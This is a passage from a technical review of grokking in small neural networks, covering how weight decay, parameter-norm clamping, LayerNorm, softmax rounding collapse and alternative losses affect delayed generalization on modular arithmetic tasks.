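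Across 27 combinations of η, λ and β, the time to reach 90% test accuracy grew almost exactly in proportion to the unit (slope 1.01 on logarithmic axes). This includes only runs that reached 90% before training ended, all with one seed. In the first run, the test loss settled at its final level about 25% more slowly than predicted. The part of the weights that is important according to the theory, measured with directions fixed at step 2,000, shrank several times more slowly. Kim takes this as a sign that the network was still learning new features, which the linear theory leaves out.

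Nobody has tested the factor 1 − β on a network that groks, since the 27 runs all used the L2 penalty. The theory also excludes algorithms such as Adam, so it doesn't apply directly to most other experiments in this literature. In AdamW, weight decay bypasses the running averages, which suggests that removal takes place on the slower timescale, 1/(ηλ).

### Delays far longer than the decay time

Some delays are much too long for weight decay alone to explain. At the usual settings for modular addition, the timescale of weight decay, 1/(ηλ), is 1,000 steps. Nanda and colleagues saw cleanup begin 8,000 steps after memorization ended, by which time an unopposed weight would have shrunk by a factor of about 3,000. The network that Varma and colleagues trained on 1,532 pairs generalized fully only after 18 million steps. The delay also depends strongly on the amount of training data, which does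 not appear in 1/(ηλ).

According to the theory of competing circuits, the loss gradient keeps restoring the memorizing circuit for as long as the network needs it to fit the training data. Weight decay can remove it only as fast as the generalizing circuit replaces it, so most of a long delay may be the time the generalizing circuit takes to form. If so, 1/(ηλ) is closer to a lower limit on the removal time than to a prediction of the whole delay.

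Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyzed a model in which slow learning of the rule causes the entire delay. Each example has one useful input, which always reveals the label but is very small (its size is ε), and many random inputs that carry no information about the label. The model can use the random inputs to fit most of its training labels by chance correlations, and it does so quickly. It multiplies the useful input by the product of two trained weights, u and v, which grows slowly from a small start, as the strength of the generalizing circuit did in the simulation by Varma and colleagues. With fewer random inputs than training examples, the random inputs can't remove the training loss completely, and what is left of it drives the learning of the useful input. This takes a time of about

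1/(εq)

where q is the share of the squared error that the random inputs can't remove. With 400 examples and 360 random inputs, q is about 0.1, so a signal of size ε = 0.01 takes a time of about 1,000 to learn. This happens without any weight decay.

In this model, weight decay reduces what the network finally learns from the useful input. If 1 stands for complete reliance on it, the final value is

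1 − λ/(εq), or 0 if that is negative

A weaker signal takes larger weights to use, and the penalty discourages larger weights more. At λ = 0.001 in the same example, the result is exactly 0 and the model never generalizes, though it does without weight decay. With a signal ten times stronger, the model generalized at every λ that Gning and Dohmatob tried.

Their results are proofs for a model far simpler than a transformer, backed by numerical solutions of its equations. They show that stronger weight decay does not always shorten the delay, even when the training data remain easy to fit. Truong and colleagues found the fastest grokking at λ = 1, the largest value at which all their runs succeeded. On modular addition, the next value, λ = 2, gave the longest delays.

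## Whether the norm is a cause

Under weight decay, the parameter norm usually falls as a network groks. This fall could cause grokking or be a by-product of the switch to a more efficient circuit. Ordinary training runs can't distinguish these possibilities, so several groups have changed the norm directly and measured the effect on the time to grok.

### Holding the norm at a chosen value

*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* reports the most detailed experiment of this kind, in which a network with one hidden layer and no normalization layers was trained on addition modulo 59. In ordinary runs at λ = 1, test accuracy passed 90% when the combined norm of the weight matrices was about 55. This value stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the share of the addition table used for training rose from 30% to 65%. At λ = 3 it stayed near 49 across a tenfold range of learning rates, although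 the time to grok changed sevenfold.

Such a stable value looks like a threshold that the network has to reach before it can generalize. To test this, the researchers clamped the norm at a chosen multiple of 54.6, the value at which free runs grokked. They did this by rescaling all the weights by a common factor after every update, starting at a fixed step after memorization. Each clamped run had the same starting weights and training pairs as a free run and was identical to it until the clamp began. The researchers trained on 40% of the table, with λ = 1, 16 seeds per setting and up to 30,000 steps. The results table gives the median number of steps to grok.

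| Multiple of 54.6 | Norm | η = 0.001 | η = 0.002 | η = 0.004 | η = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 | 916 | 697 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 | 2,891 | 1,961 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 | 12,317 | 10,221 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 | 23,168 | 19,501 | 16,893 |

The networks grokked at every norm, but much later when the norm was high. At a multiple of 1.30 and η = 0.001 or 0.004, two to four of the 16 networks had not grokked when training stopped, so those two medians are slight underestimates. In a longer run of up to 160,000 steps, all 12 networks grokked.

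A finer sweep in steps of 0.05 showed that, for multiples ρ between 0.85 and 1.25, the time to grok grew exponentially:

T_grok ∝ e^(7.6ρ)

Each increase of 0.1 in ρ therefore roughly doubles the time. At 1.30 the measured time was about 30% below this curve, so the growth slows at high norms. Four larger tables, with moduli from 41 to 71, had similar exponents, between 7.1 and 7.9. But on the smallest table, modulo 31, a multiple of 0.85 left too little norm, and the network memorized but did not grok within its training time.

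The norm had to stay at its new value to have this effect. When the researchers rescaled the weights once, by a factor between 0.70 and 1.30, then let training continue, the time to grok stayed within about 15% of the run without rescaling, because the loss gradient and weight decay soon brought the norm back. Starting with small weights didn't speed up grokking either, for the same reason.

### A control on speed

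All 16 networks clamped at a norm of 62.8 generalized at every learning rate, so 54.6 is not a threshold that the norm must fall below before a network can generalize. The norm therefore controls how quickly a network generalizes but not whether it can.

This also explains why free runs seem to have a threshold. At a norm of 71, a network needs about 28,000 steps to grok, but weight decay alone would shrink its norm from 71 to 54.6 in about 260 steps at η = 0.001 and λ = 1. Even if the loss gradient slows the fall considerably, the network leaves the high norms long before it can generalize there. It groks once its norm is low enough that generalization is fast compared with the remaining decay. With weaker weight decay, a network stays at high norms for longer and should grok at a higher norm. This matches the free runs, which grokked at norms of about 49, 55 and 63 for λ = 3, 1 and 0.3.

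The same group had earlier stopped training after 20,000 steps, which partly led it to conclude that a network with a frozen high norm never groks. At a multiple of 1.30 and η = 0.001, no seed grokked within those 20,000 steps.

Under the clamp, AdamW's weight decay shrinks all the weights by the same 0.1%, and the next rescaling undoes this. The network still generalizes, so generalization doesn't require a steadily falling norm. The efficiency theory offers a possible reason: a network with a fixed norm can't lower its training loss by enlarging all its weights, but it can by moving norm from the memorizing circuit to the more efficient generalizing one. The researchers did not measure the strength of the two circuits under the clamp, so this remains an interpretation.

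They also did not derive the exponential. A high norm may slow learning by enlarging the logits, since the cross-entropy gradient shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. Adam partly cancels this effect, so the explanation is incomplete at best.

### Clamping compared with weight decay

Clamping the norm at a low value might speed up grokking only because it acts like stronger weight decay. To check, the researchers trained unclamped networks with λ from 1 to 8 and plotted the time to grok against the norm at grokking. The low-clamp results lay on the same curve, so the researchers do not count the speed-up as a separate effect of the norm.

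They do claim a separate effect for high clamps, arguing that no value of λ makes a network grok at a norm between 63 and 71. Their free runs cast doubt on this, because the run at λ = 0.3 grokked at a norm of about 63, the same as the 1.15 clamp. The comparison curve left out all values of λ below 1, which give high norms. Comparing the clamp with free runs at λ = 0.3 or 0.1 would show whether clamping delays grokking longer than weak weight decay does at the same norm.

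On the kind of task Merrill and colleagues used, multiplying a few entries from a row of +1s and −1s, weak weight decay did reproduce the delay. Results for both high and low clamps lay on the curve for free runs. The researchers suggest that this task has many general solutions, spread over a range of norms, while modular addition has essentially one.

The finding that the norm affects the speed of grokking still holds. Identical networks with their norms clamped at different values grokked at very different times. Clamping at a multiple of 1.00 produced no delay, so the repeated rescaling itself is not the cause. It is less clear how far the norm acts independently of the other effects of weight decay. The clamp also changes several things at once, including the size of the logits and how much each update changes the direction of the weights.

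### What LayerNorm changes

These results come from networks without normalization layers. LayerNorm, one such layer, rescales each activation vector separately, so doubling every weight in the layers before it changes neither its output nor the network's predictions. The norm of those earlier weights is therefore weak evidence of what the network computes.

In a one-layer transformer with LayerNorm, the total norm at grokking was no longer stable across training-set sizes, with a standard deviation of 15–17% of its mean. The norm of the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final activations into logits, varied by only 3–5%. The unembedding comes after the last LayerNorm, so its size still sets the size of the logits.

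Clamping the norm had much less effect in this network, where the researchers fixed the norm of one group of weights at a time. Holding the unembedding above its usual norm delayed grokking by up to a factor of two, and clamping a group before the normalization had a comparable effect. The unembedding norm was stable at grokking, but changing it made little difference, so a stable norm doesn't show that the norm controls the timing.

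When they removed LayerNorm from the same transformer, the strong effect returned:

| Multiple of the norm in free runs (37) | Median steps to grok |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 718 |
| 1.00 | 6,608 |
| 1.15 | 73,966 |
| 1.20 | 99,920 |

All 16 networks grokked at each setting. The exponential form also held for this second type of network, but the exponent was about 15, twice that of the simpler network.

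*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, by a separate group at Google DeepMind, reports a stronger effect of normalization in the opposite direction. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on 20% of the addition table modulo 117 for up to a million steps, repeatedly rescaling its weights to their starting norm. Without LayerNorm, the rescaled networks generalized quickly and consistently across seeds. With LayerNorm, they did not generalize.

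The problem was in the attention layer. At the start of training, LayerNorm made this layer's inputs much larger than they would otherwise have been, which made attention focus almost entirely on one symbol. Such sharp attention is hard to train. A network whose weights are not rescaled can soften it by shrinking the matrices that compute attention, but the rescaling prevented this. When the researchers applied weight decay to LayerNorm's scale parameters (learned multipliers that set the size of its output), the networks generalized again.

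According to both studies, the total norm is the wrong quantity to track in a network with LayerNorm. Their results differ on whether fixing norms can do serious harm, probably because one study fixed only one group of weights at a time and let the others adjust. The DeepMind result also shows that normalization doesn't make every weight norm irrelevant, since the size of the inputs to attention determined whether these networks could generalize.

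### Turning the weights

The DeepMind researchers attribute the effect of the norm to the effective learning rate. Adam takes steps of roughly the same size whatever the size of the weights, so a step turns a large set of weights less than a small one:

effective learning rate = η / ‖θ‖

On this view, weight decay helps because smaller weights change direction faster, which lets the network replace the features it used to memorize. Raising the learning rate η should have the same benefit without any fall in the norm. In runs where the norm was free to change, η affected grokking more than λ. Raising η could also trigger grokking on demand in transformers with a fixed norm, LayerNorm and weight decay on the LayerNorm scale parameters. These networks were first trained with a learning rate too low for grokking, in some cases for several hundred thousand steps. Raising it to 0.01 made them generalize,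 but raising it to 0.001 did not.

These networks generalized at a constant norm, which is strong evidence that the norm doesn't have to fall. That doesn't show that the effective learning rate explains the clamp results, and the table for addition modulo 59 suggests that the rate can't explain them. A network with norm 71.0 and η = 0.002 has a higher effective learning rate than one with norm 46.4 and η = 0.001 (0.000028 against 0.000022), so it should grok sooner if that rate decides the timing, but it took about 15 times as long. Increasing η eightfold made grokking only 1.7 to 3.2 times as fast, depending on the norm, while raising the norm by about 50% slowed it 19-fold at η = 0.001.

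The effective learning rate formula fits best in networks whose predictions don't depend on the size of their weights. In these networks, predictions change only when the weights change direction, so the norm can affect them only through the speed of that change. In a network without normalization, a larger norm also enlarges the logits, which may explain why the clamp has a much larger effect there. The DeepMind study tested only the starting norm, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the exponential.

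### Sparse subnetworks with the same norm

Experiments on networks with most of their weights removed also challenge the view that the norm is a cause. Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, trained a one-hidden-layer network on addition modulo 67 until it generalized. They then removed the smallest 60% of its weights, reset the rest to their starting values and retrained this sparse network. Its test accuracy rose almost together with its training accuracy. Sparse networks taken from the original before it had grokked did not generalize fully.

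Removing weights also lowers the norm, so Minegishi and colleagues compared the sparse network with full networks whose starting weights they had scaled down to the same norm. The full networks generalized much later. The researchers concluded that the arrangement of the weights matters and that the norm does not explain the delay.

The clamp results weaken the second half of this conclusion. Minegishi and colleagues matched the norm only at the start, and a single rescaling of the weights has almost no lasting effect on the time to grok. Their comparison, which used three seeds, shows that a small starting norm isn't the source of the sparse network's advantage. It doesn't show what would have happened if the full network had stayed at a lower norm. The sparse network also had a head start, because the researchers chose which weights to keep using a network that had already learned the rule.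 When they plotted which weights remained, they found periodic patterns that matched the rotation method.

Still, the norm alone can't easily explain the result, because the sparse and full networks converged to similar norms during training but took very different times to grok. Sparsity alone didn't help either, since networks with the same share of weights removed at random, or by three standard methods that choose weights before training, did no better than the full network. So the exponential found by clamping the norm can hold only for networks that are otherwise alike. A network with part of the general circuit built in can generalize much sooner at the same norm.

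Minegishi and colleagues also started from a network that had memorized its data and trained only the choice of which weights to remove, leaving the rest unchanged. Test accuracy reached 92% after 2,000 epochs, while ordinary training with weight decay reached 95% after 1,000 and 100% after 1,400. They present the first result as generalization without any change to the weights, but setting weights to zero reduces the parameter norm, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of structure from the effect of the norm. It does show that a network that has memorized its training data can already contain most of a general solution, which other weights interfere with.

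### A norm-matched control

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, argue that the real driver is the shape of the network's internal representations. They took the activations of the last layer before the output for 512 training examples and measured how the variation among them was spread over 128 directions. If q_k is the share of the variation in direction k, the spectral entropy is

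H = −Σ q_k log q_k / log 128

H is 1 when the variation is spread evenly over all directions and 0 when it lies along just one. In a one-layer transformer trained on 20% of the table for addition modulo 97, H fell slowly from about 0.78 and averaged 0.609 when the network grokked. A curve fitted to the distance of H from 0.609 explained about half of the variation in the time remaining until grokking, while one fitted to the norm explained 7%.

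Neither the entropy of 0.609 nor the norm of 54.6 is a strict threshold. The entropy value is an average over ten seeds, which ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, so at least one network generalized before its entropy had fallen to 0.609. The researchers nevertheless report that every run crossed the threshold before generalizing.

One experiment tested whether the fall in entropy plays a causal role. At every training step, part of each example's activations was replaced with 10% of another example's, and the model was trained on the average of the ordinary loss and the loss from these mixed activations. This kept the entropy from falling as it usually does. To rule out an effect through the norm, the experiment was repeated with the weights rescaled to follow the norm of the ordinary runs.

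| Condition | Networks that grokked | Mean steps to grok |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10 of 10 | 14,360 |
| Mixed activations | 10 of 10 | 19,420 |
| Mixed activations, norm matched | 28 of 30 | 22,664 |

The delay at a matched norm shows that mixing doesn't slow grokking by changing the norm. The researchers never varied the norm alone, so it could still have an effect. The delay also can't be attributed to entropy alone, because mixing changes the gradients and Adam's running averages, which Truong and colleagues acknowledge could account for some of the delay.

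Three of the four researchers who wrote the entropy paper also wrote the clamp paper, in which they call the norm the dominant control on the time to grok. In the entropy paper, they call entropy "the primary driver" of the delay and say that the norm is not. Both sets of results can be right even though these claims conflict. The norm may set how fast a network builds the general circuit, while the entropy tracks how much of it the network has built. A network could then have the same norm early and late in building the circuit, which would make the norm a poor guide to the time remaining. This explanation would also account for why mixing can slow grokking without any change in the norm.

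Some of the observations are harder to reconcile. In the entropy study, the norm rose and then levelled off before grokking, and accurate networks had high norms. In the group's earlier work on the delay formula, the norm of a one-layer transformer on the same task fell by about two-thirds after memorization, with the same η and λ. The earlier network trained on half the table instead of a fifth, but it isn't obvious why this would make the norm fall instead of rise. It is also unclear from the settings in the entropy paper whether the transformer had normalization layers, which would affect how much its total norm matters.

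The two papers also report conflicting results for simpler networks without attention. In the entropy study, one such network memorized addition modulo 41 but didn't generalize in 80,000 steps, although its entropy fell to 0.15. Truong and colleagues suggest that these networks lack built-in tendencies suited to the task. In the clamp study, a network without attention grokked on the same modulus with all 12 seeds at every norm tested, always in fewer than 47,000 steps. Differences in setup may explain the conflict, but the failure can't be a general property of networks without attention.

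The evidence for the exponential relationship comes from this one small group. The DeepMind study is the closest independent test, and it supports the more basic finding that a network can grok at a constant norm. A replication would need to hold otherwise identical networks at several norms, as the clamp study did, and train them until the slowest finishes.

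## Grokking without weight decay

The efficiency explanation relies on weight decay to move a network from memorizing to generalizing, so the most direct objection to it is that networks can grok with λ = 0. The evidence seems to conflict. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the pairs for addition modulo 113 and saw no grokking without regularization. Power and colleagues trained on half the pairs for division modulo 97 and saw grokking without it, after nearly a million steps. Much of the disagreement probably comes from rounding in the loss calculation.

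### Slingshots

Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, studied the long delay between fitting the training data and generalizing in runs like the one by Power and colleagues. They trained a two-layer transformer with about 450,000 parameters on modular division, using Adam with η = 0.001 and λ = 0. Training accuracy was high by about step 300, but test accuracy started to improve only after step 100,000.

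Thilak and colleagues found that the norm of the last layer, which produces the logits, moved in cycles they called slingshots. In each cycle, the norm rose quickly while the training loss stayed near zero. Then the loss spiked, the network got some training examples wrong, and the norm levelled off until the next rise. The network's internal features barely changed while the norm was rising but changed quickly around the spike, when test accuracy usually jumped too.

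They then varied ε, the small constant in the denominator of Adam's update. At the default of 10⁻⁸, the network went through several slingshots and grokked. Larger values gave fewer slingshots and later grokking, and at 10⁻⁵ the network showed no slingshots or signs of generalization after 500,000 updates. Without weight decay, grokking on these tasks almost always occurred with slingshots. Adding weight decay made the network generalize about as well, much sooner and without the instability.

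Thilak and colleagues had no firm explanation for the spikes, but they suspected that the norm grows until the loss surface becomes too sharply curved for Adam's steps. Later papers traced the spikes to rounding.

### Rounding errors in the loss

The loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin of the correct logit. Networks usually train with 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits. Once m passes about 16.6, adding e^(−m) to 1 gives exactly 1, so the computed loss and the gradient for the correct logit are both exactly zero. The gradients for the wrong logits stay nonzero because the computer doesn't have to add them to 1. Prieto and colleagues named this state softmax collapse. The threshold for m is about 5.5 in a common 16-bit format and 36.7 with 64-bit numbers.

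They tested its effect on a network with two hidden layers, trained on addition modulo 113 with λ = 0. When the network was trained on 40% of the pairs, test accuracy never rose above chance. With larger training sets it began to rise, but stopped once a large fraction of the examples had collapsed. Computing the softmax in 64-bit precision delayed this. In another run that would otherwise have generalized, they removed the gradient for the correct answers from epoch 6,000 onwards, and learning stopped at that point too.

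This offers a partial explanation for the conflicting results. A small training set is easier to memorize, so the margins grow sooner and the collapse can come before the network generalizes. Nanda and colleagues used a smaller share of the table than Power and colleagues. However, Barron and colleagues point out that Nanda and colleagues already used 64-bit numbers to reduce such errors, so their margins could grow much larger before a collapse. Their networks may have stopped learning for another reason. In some of Prieto and colleagues' runs, the gradients became so small compared with Adam's ε that learning ended before any collapse.

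*Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) explains how the collapse leads to slingshots. In exact arithmetic, the upward push on an example's correct logit equals the total downward push on its wrong logits. After the collapse, only the downward pushes remain. They move the last layer's weights in one common direction and its input features in the opposite direction. Each drift speeds up the other, so both grow exponentially.

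Eventually the margin of some example falls back below the limit and its gradient returns. By then Adam has averaged tiny gradients for so long that it divides the new one by a very small number. Liu, Cao and colleagues estimated from the size of the gradients that the step would be about 0.0004 per weight. They measured the same value at a spike, compared with about 0.00001 just before it. The large step makes the predictions almost random. Calculating only the loss in 64 bits, with the weights still in 32 bits, removed the spikes.

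The spikes also disappeared when they subtracted the average from each example's logit gradients, so that the gradients summed to zero again. But on addition modulo 31, this correction restores only 1/31 of the gradient the correct logit should have. Barron and colleagues found that networks with this correction reached only about 49% test accuracy when ε was 10⁻¹².

Barron and colleagues instead rewrote the calculation. These two expressions for the gradient of the correct logit are equal in exact arithmetic:

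1/(1 + e^(−m)) − 1 = −e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m))

The left side, which standard software uses, rounds to zero at a large margin. The right side stays accurate up to a margin of about 88, even with 32-bit numbers.

It is less clear whether slingshots help a network generalize. In a modular division run by Liu, Cao and colleagues, test accuracy rose at every spike and reached 100% after 500,000 steps. They suggest that the spikes knock the network out of its current solution. Barron and colleagues saw the opposite in a two-layer network without LayerNorm, trained on a² + b² modulo 97 with λ = 0. Test accuracy had reached 61% when the margins hit the rounding limit around step 1,250, and a single spike cut it to 23%. With the rewritten loss, test accuracy kept rising to 85%.

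Barron and colleagues think LayerNorm explains the difference. When LayerNorm comes just before the output layer, a spike enlarges the weights without enlarging the logits. This lowers the effective learning rate, which may steady training. That is hard to reconcile with the DeepMind experiments on fixed-norm networks, in which raising the learning rate made the networks generalize. No one has directly tested either explanation of the benefit.

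### Two ways to avoid the collapse

Prieto and colleagues designed two changes to training that allow generalization without any regularization. StableMax replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) if x < 0

The probability of an answer is its value of s divided by the sum of s over all answers. Suppose there are two answers, with logits 20 and 0. Softmax makes the first about 485 million times as likely as the second, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds its probability to 1. StableMax makes it 21 times as likely, so a gradient remains.

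With this change and λ = 0, the network trained on 40% of the addition table, which had previously stayed at chance on the test set, grokked. The method also worked on other standard tasks. The weight norm increased substantially while the networks generalized. The output weights of a network trained on addition were concentrated on a few frequencies, much as in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed. Prieto and colleagues call this comparison superficial, but the similarity suggests that the periodic structure can form without a cleanup driven by weight decay.

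Their other method, ⊥Grad, removes the part of the gradient that points along the weights. If g is the gradient, the network follows

g⊥ = g − (θ·g / θ·θ) θ

where the dots stand for multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. After perfect training accuracy, the removed part mostly just enlarges the logits. Plain gradient descent with this change reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without first memorizing the training data. On addition modulo 113, ⊥Grad was also faster than AdamW with the best value of λ that the researchers found.

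⊥Grad takes small steps at right angles to the weights, which barely change their norm, so it resembles the clamping experiments, in which networks generalized at a fixed norm. It also removes the delay before generalization, which suggests that during much of the delay in grokking, training mainly enlarges the logits.

These results show that a network can generalize on modular addition without weight decay, but not that StableMax is the better loss. With λ = 1 for both losses, Barron and colleagues found that on addition modulo 31, margins under StableMax grew into the thousands and test accuracy averaged 97%, compared with 100% for their corrected cross-entropy.

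### What weight decay still does

According to Prieto and colleagues, weight decay mainly keeps the logits small enough to avoid rounding errors and opposes the part of the gradient that only scales up the weights. This would explain why networks with weight decay generalize late. At first, enlarging the weights reduces the cross-entropy loss by more than it adds to the penalty. The rest of the gradient, which can change predictions, determines the direction of training only once these two effects balance.

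These roles alone don't explain ungrokking, because weight decay would limit the logits whether the network memorized or generalized. Something must also favour memorization on small subsets. This may be the rest of the gradient, which would favour the more efficient circuit when the norm can't grow.

Weight decay may help even after the rounding problem is gone. With the corrected loss of Barron and colleagues, the network on a² + b² modulo 97 reached 85% with λ = 0, and the same type of network reached 100% with λ = 0.2. The two experiments used different values of ε, so the comparison is only suggestive.

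Other methods of limiting the size of the logits can replace weight decay. Prieto and colleagues induced grokking by penalizing large logits, and by replacing the exponential in the softmax with the polynomial 1 + x + x²/2. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards a probability slightly below 1 for the correct answer, prevented the collapse but gave only partial generalization. An L1 penalty, which sums the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares, did not make the transformers of Nanda and colleagues grok. Prieto and colleagues suggest that this penalty shrinks large weights too little, because it pulls equally on every weight, whereas scaling up the logits enlarges large weights the most.

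### Generalization while the norm rises

In *When Data Falls Short*, student networks learned from a grokked teacher and generalized with λ = 0 while their weight norms rose. The paper presents this as evidence against all explanations based on weight norm. However, the students trained with StableMax, which already allows grokking without weight decay. They also had a teacher, and without one, networks trained on 30% of the pairs modulo 107 grokked within 15,000 steps with weight decay but not with λ = 0. Like the runs by Prieto and colleagues, the experiment shows that the norm need not fall, but it provides little evidence about ordinary networks without a teacher.

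The norm can also rise when the training penalty favours something other than a small norm. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025), by Notsawo and colleagues, extends the regularization explanation to sparsity (few non-zero weights) and low rank (weight matrices made from a few simple patterns). According to Gning and Dohmatob, the paper shows that a shrinking Euclidean norm, the parameter norm used throughout this account, is not a universal sign of generalization. If the general solution is sparse but has a few large weights, a sparsity penalty can lead the network to it even as the Euclidean norm rises.

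The two kinds of penalty are less separate than they look. Gning and Dohmatob point out that ordinary weight decay becomes a sparsity penalty when a model multiplies two weights together. In their model, the reliance on the useful input is c = εuv, where u and v are weights and ε is the size of the input. Since u² + v² is never less than 2|uv|, the smallest possible penalty for a given c is

(λ/2)(u² + v²) = (λ/ε)|c|

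This is an L1 penalty on c, so "weight decay" can favour different solutions in different architectures.

Golechha's *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-World Tasks* (2024) studies grokking beyond arithmetic. Liu, Cao and colleagues list it among the studies that found grokking without explicit regularization, and note that many of these studies used squared error instead of cross-entropy. How widely the efficiency explanation applies depends heavily on the choice of loss.

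### Efficiency as a ratio

The reply to the rising-norm results is that efficiency is a ratio, which can improve while the norm itself goes up.

For a network whose outputs grow as the power κ of its weights, the usual measure is the normalized margin:

normalized margin = (correct logit − largest wrong logit) / ‖θ‖^κ

The normalized margin is the smallest lead on any training example, divided by the parameter norm to the power κ. Scaling all the weights together multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't depend on the weights' overall size. A circuit that needs a norm of P to produce a lead of 1 has a normalized margin of 1/P^κ, so the more efficient circuit has the larger normalized margin.

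Lyu and Li (2020), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended Soudry and colleagues' result on linear classifiers to homogeneous networks. After such a network fits its training data, gradient descent without weight decay tends to increase the normalized margin. Gradient descent may therefore favour a generalizing circuit for the same reason that weight decay does.

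An invented example shows how the norm can rise in the meantime. Suppose, as in the simulation by Varma and colleagues, that the generalizing circuit needs a norm of 1 for a lead of 1, and the memorizing circuit needs a norm of 2. If κ = 2, the squared norm is w_G + 4w_M, where w_G and w_M are the strengths of the two circuits.

| Stage | w_G | w_M | Lead on training pairs | Norm | Normalized margin | Answer on an unseen pair |
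|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 0.25 | wrong |
| Middle | 9 | 11 | 20 | 7.3 | 0.38 | wrong |
| Late | 64 | 0 | 64 | 8.0 | 1.00 | right |

The norm doubles from start to finish, but the normalized margin quadruples. A memorizing circuit would need a norm of 16 to match the final lead. The network has moved to the circuit that needs less norm for the same lead, but a plot of the norm alone would seem to contradict the efficiency explanation.

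The example also shows why the reply is weaker in practice than in theory. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but Prieto and colleagues point out that softmax collapse can stop the margin from improving. With 113 possible answers and equal wrong logits, training reaches the 32-bit rounding limit when the correct logit leads by about 21. Learning would stop soon after the middle stage, with the unseen pairs still wrong.

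Even with exact arithmetic, plain gradient descent would be far too slow. Thilak and colleagues cite the result by Soudry and colleagues that the loss falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the number of steps. Because the loss shrinks exponentially with the lead, the lead grows only logarithmically with t. Going from a lead of 20 to one of 64 would take about 10¹⁹ times as many steps. According to Liu, Cao and colleagues, Lyu and colleagues estimate that grokking with cross-entropy, plain gradient descent and no weight decay would need about 10¹⁰⁰ steps.

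Adam shortens this greatly because it enlarges small gradients. Thilak and colleagues cite a proof that networks with the scaling property also turn towards the widest margin under RMSProp, a close relative of Adam, and under Adam without momentum. But the runs that grokked used Adam with momentum, mostly on transformers, which have the scaling property only approximately.

The reply also doesn't cover some of the clearest results in which the norm rises. Lyu and Li's theorem requires a loss that falls exponentially as the margin grows. The StableMax loss falls much more slowly, so the theorem doesn't apply to the networks that Prieto and colleagues trained with it. Those networks may still have moved to a larger normalized margin, but the published curves show total norm instead. Computing the normalized margin before and after the jump in test accuracy would show whether they did.

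### Grokking with squared error

With squared error loss, the logits don't grow without limit, so softmax collapse can't occur and the argument about ever-growing margins doesn't apply. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2024) reports grokking with this loss and no regularization.

"Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics" explains the delay before generalization by how quickly a network changes its features, and this explanation doesn't require the parameter norm to fall. The network starts in a "lazy" phase, the kernel regime that Lyu and colleagues studied, in which its features barely change. It generalizes only in the "rich" phase, when it begins to learn features suited to the task. The delay depends on how well the starting features match the task and on how fast the network learns new ones. Multiplying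 the network's outputs by a constant can lengthen or shorten the delay.

Lyu and colleagues produced a similar change of regime with large starting weights and weight decay, so the two accounts overlap. They differ on what ends the kernel regime. According to Kumar and colleagues, continued training on squared error is enough, but that seems to hold only for shallow networks. In experiments by Prieto and colleagues, networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalize under squared error without regularization, and neither did networks trained with cross-entropy. Changing the output scale changed when these networks overfitted but never made them grok.

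Some models that grok have essentially no competing circuits. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi et al., 2024) studies a linear model whose accuracy rises sharply after a delay. Gning and Dohmatob explain that this rise can occur without any new representation, because accuracy counts each answer as either right or wrong. Mallinar et al. (2024) found grokking on modular arithmetic in recursive feature machines, which are not neural networks and don't learn by gradient descent. Both cases show that delayed generalization can have causes other than competition between circuits, but neither refutes the claim that weight decay favours efficient circuits in transformers.

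### A general solution that needs more norm

The model that Gning and Dohmatob analyzed is a harder case, because its generalizing solution can require a larger parameter norm than memorization does. The model first memorizes using many random inputs, and later learns to rely on the one useful input.

The paper doesn't compare the norms of the two solutions, but both norms follow from its equations. In its setting of 400 examples and 360 random inputs, the best fit with random inputs alone has a norm of about 3, whatever the size ε of the useful input. Relying on the useful input alone requires εuv = 1, which gives a norm of √(2/ε) when u = v.

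| | Random inputs only | Useful input only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training examples | about 99.9% | 100% |
| Accuracy on unseen examples | 50% | 100% |
| Norm when ε = 0.1 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Norm when ε = 0.01 | 3.0 | 14.1 |

The outputs on training examples are almost the same size in both columns, about 0.9 on average in the first and exactly 1 in the second. The general solution is therefore less efficient by Varma and colleagues' definition, and at ε = 0.01 it needs almost five times the norm. The model still moves to it when λ = 0, which neither weight decay nor the margin argument can explain. The training error that remains because of the random inputs drives this move.

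This driving force disappears if the random inputs can fit the labels exactly. When there are more random inputs than examples, the training error and its gradient go to zero, and test accuracy stays at chance. In exact arithmetic, the gradient of a network trained with cross-entropy never quite reaches zero.

The delay in this model also depends on how much the model initially relies on the useful input. For 400 examples, 360 random inputs and ε = 0.01, the theory implies that making this initial reliance ten times smaller lengthens the delay by about 1,150 units of training time. Gning and Dohmatob found the same logarithmic dependence in their simulations.

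Gning and Dohmatob's model is a counterexample to any general rule that networks grok because the general solution needs less norm. It is weaker evidence about modular addition, where Varma and colleagues measured the norms of both circuits in trained networks. In the model, the norm that the general solution needs depends on the size of the useful input, which the researchers chose. A real network also has to discover the useful features first, which the model leaves out.

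## What weight decay does in language-model pretraining

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens of text, usually with weight decay switched on. For weight decay to move such a model from memorizing to general circuits as Varma and colleagues describe, pretraining would need the features that make their explanation work on modular addition:

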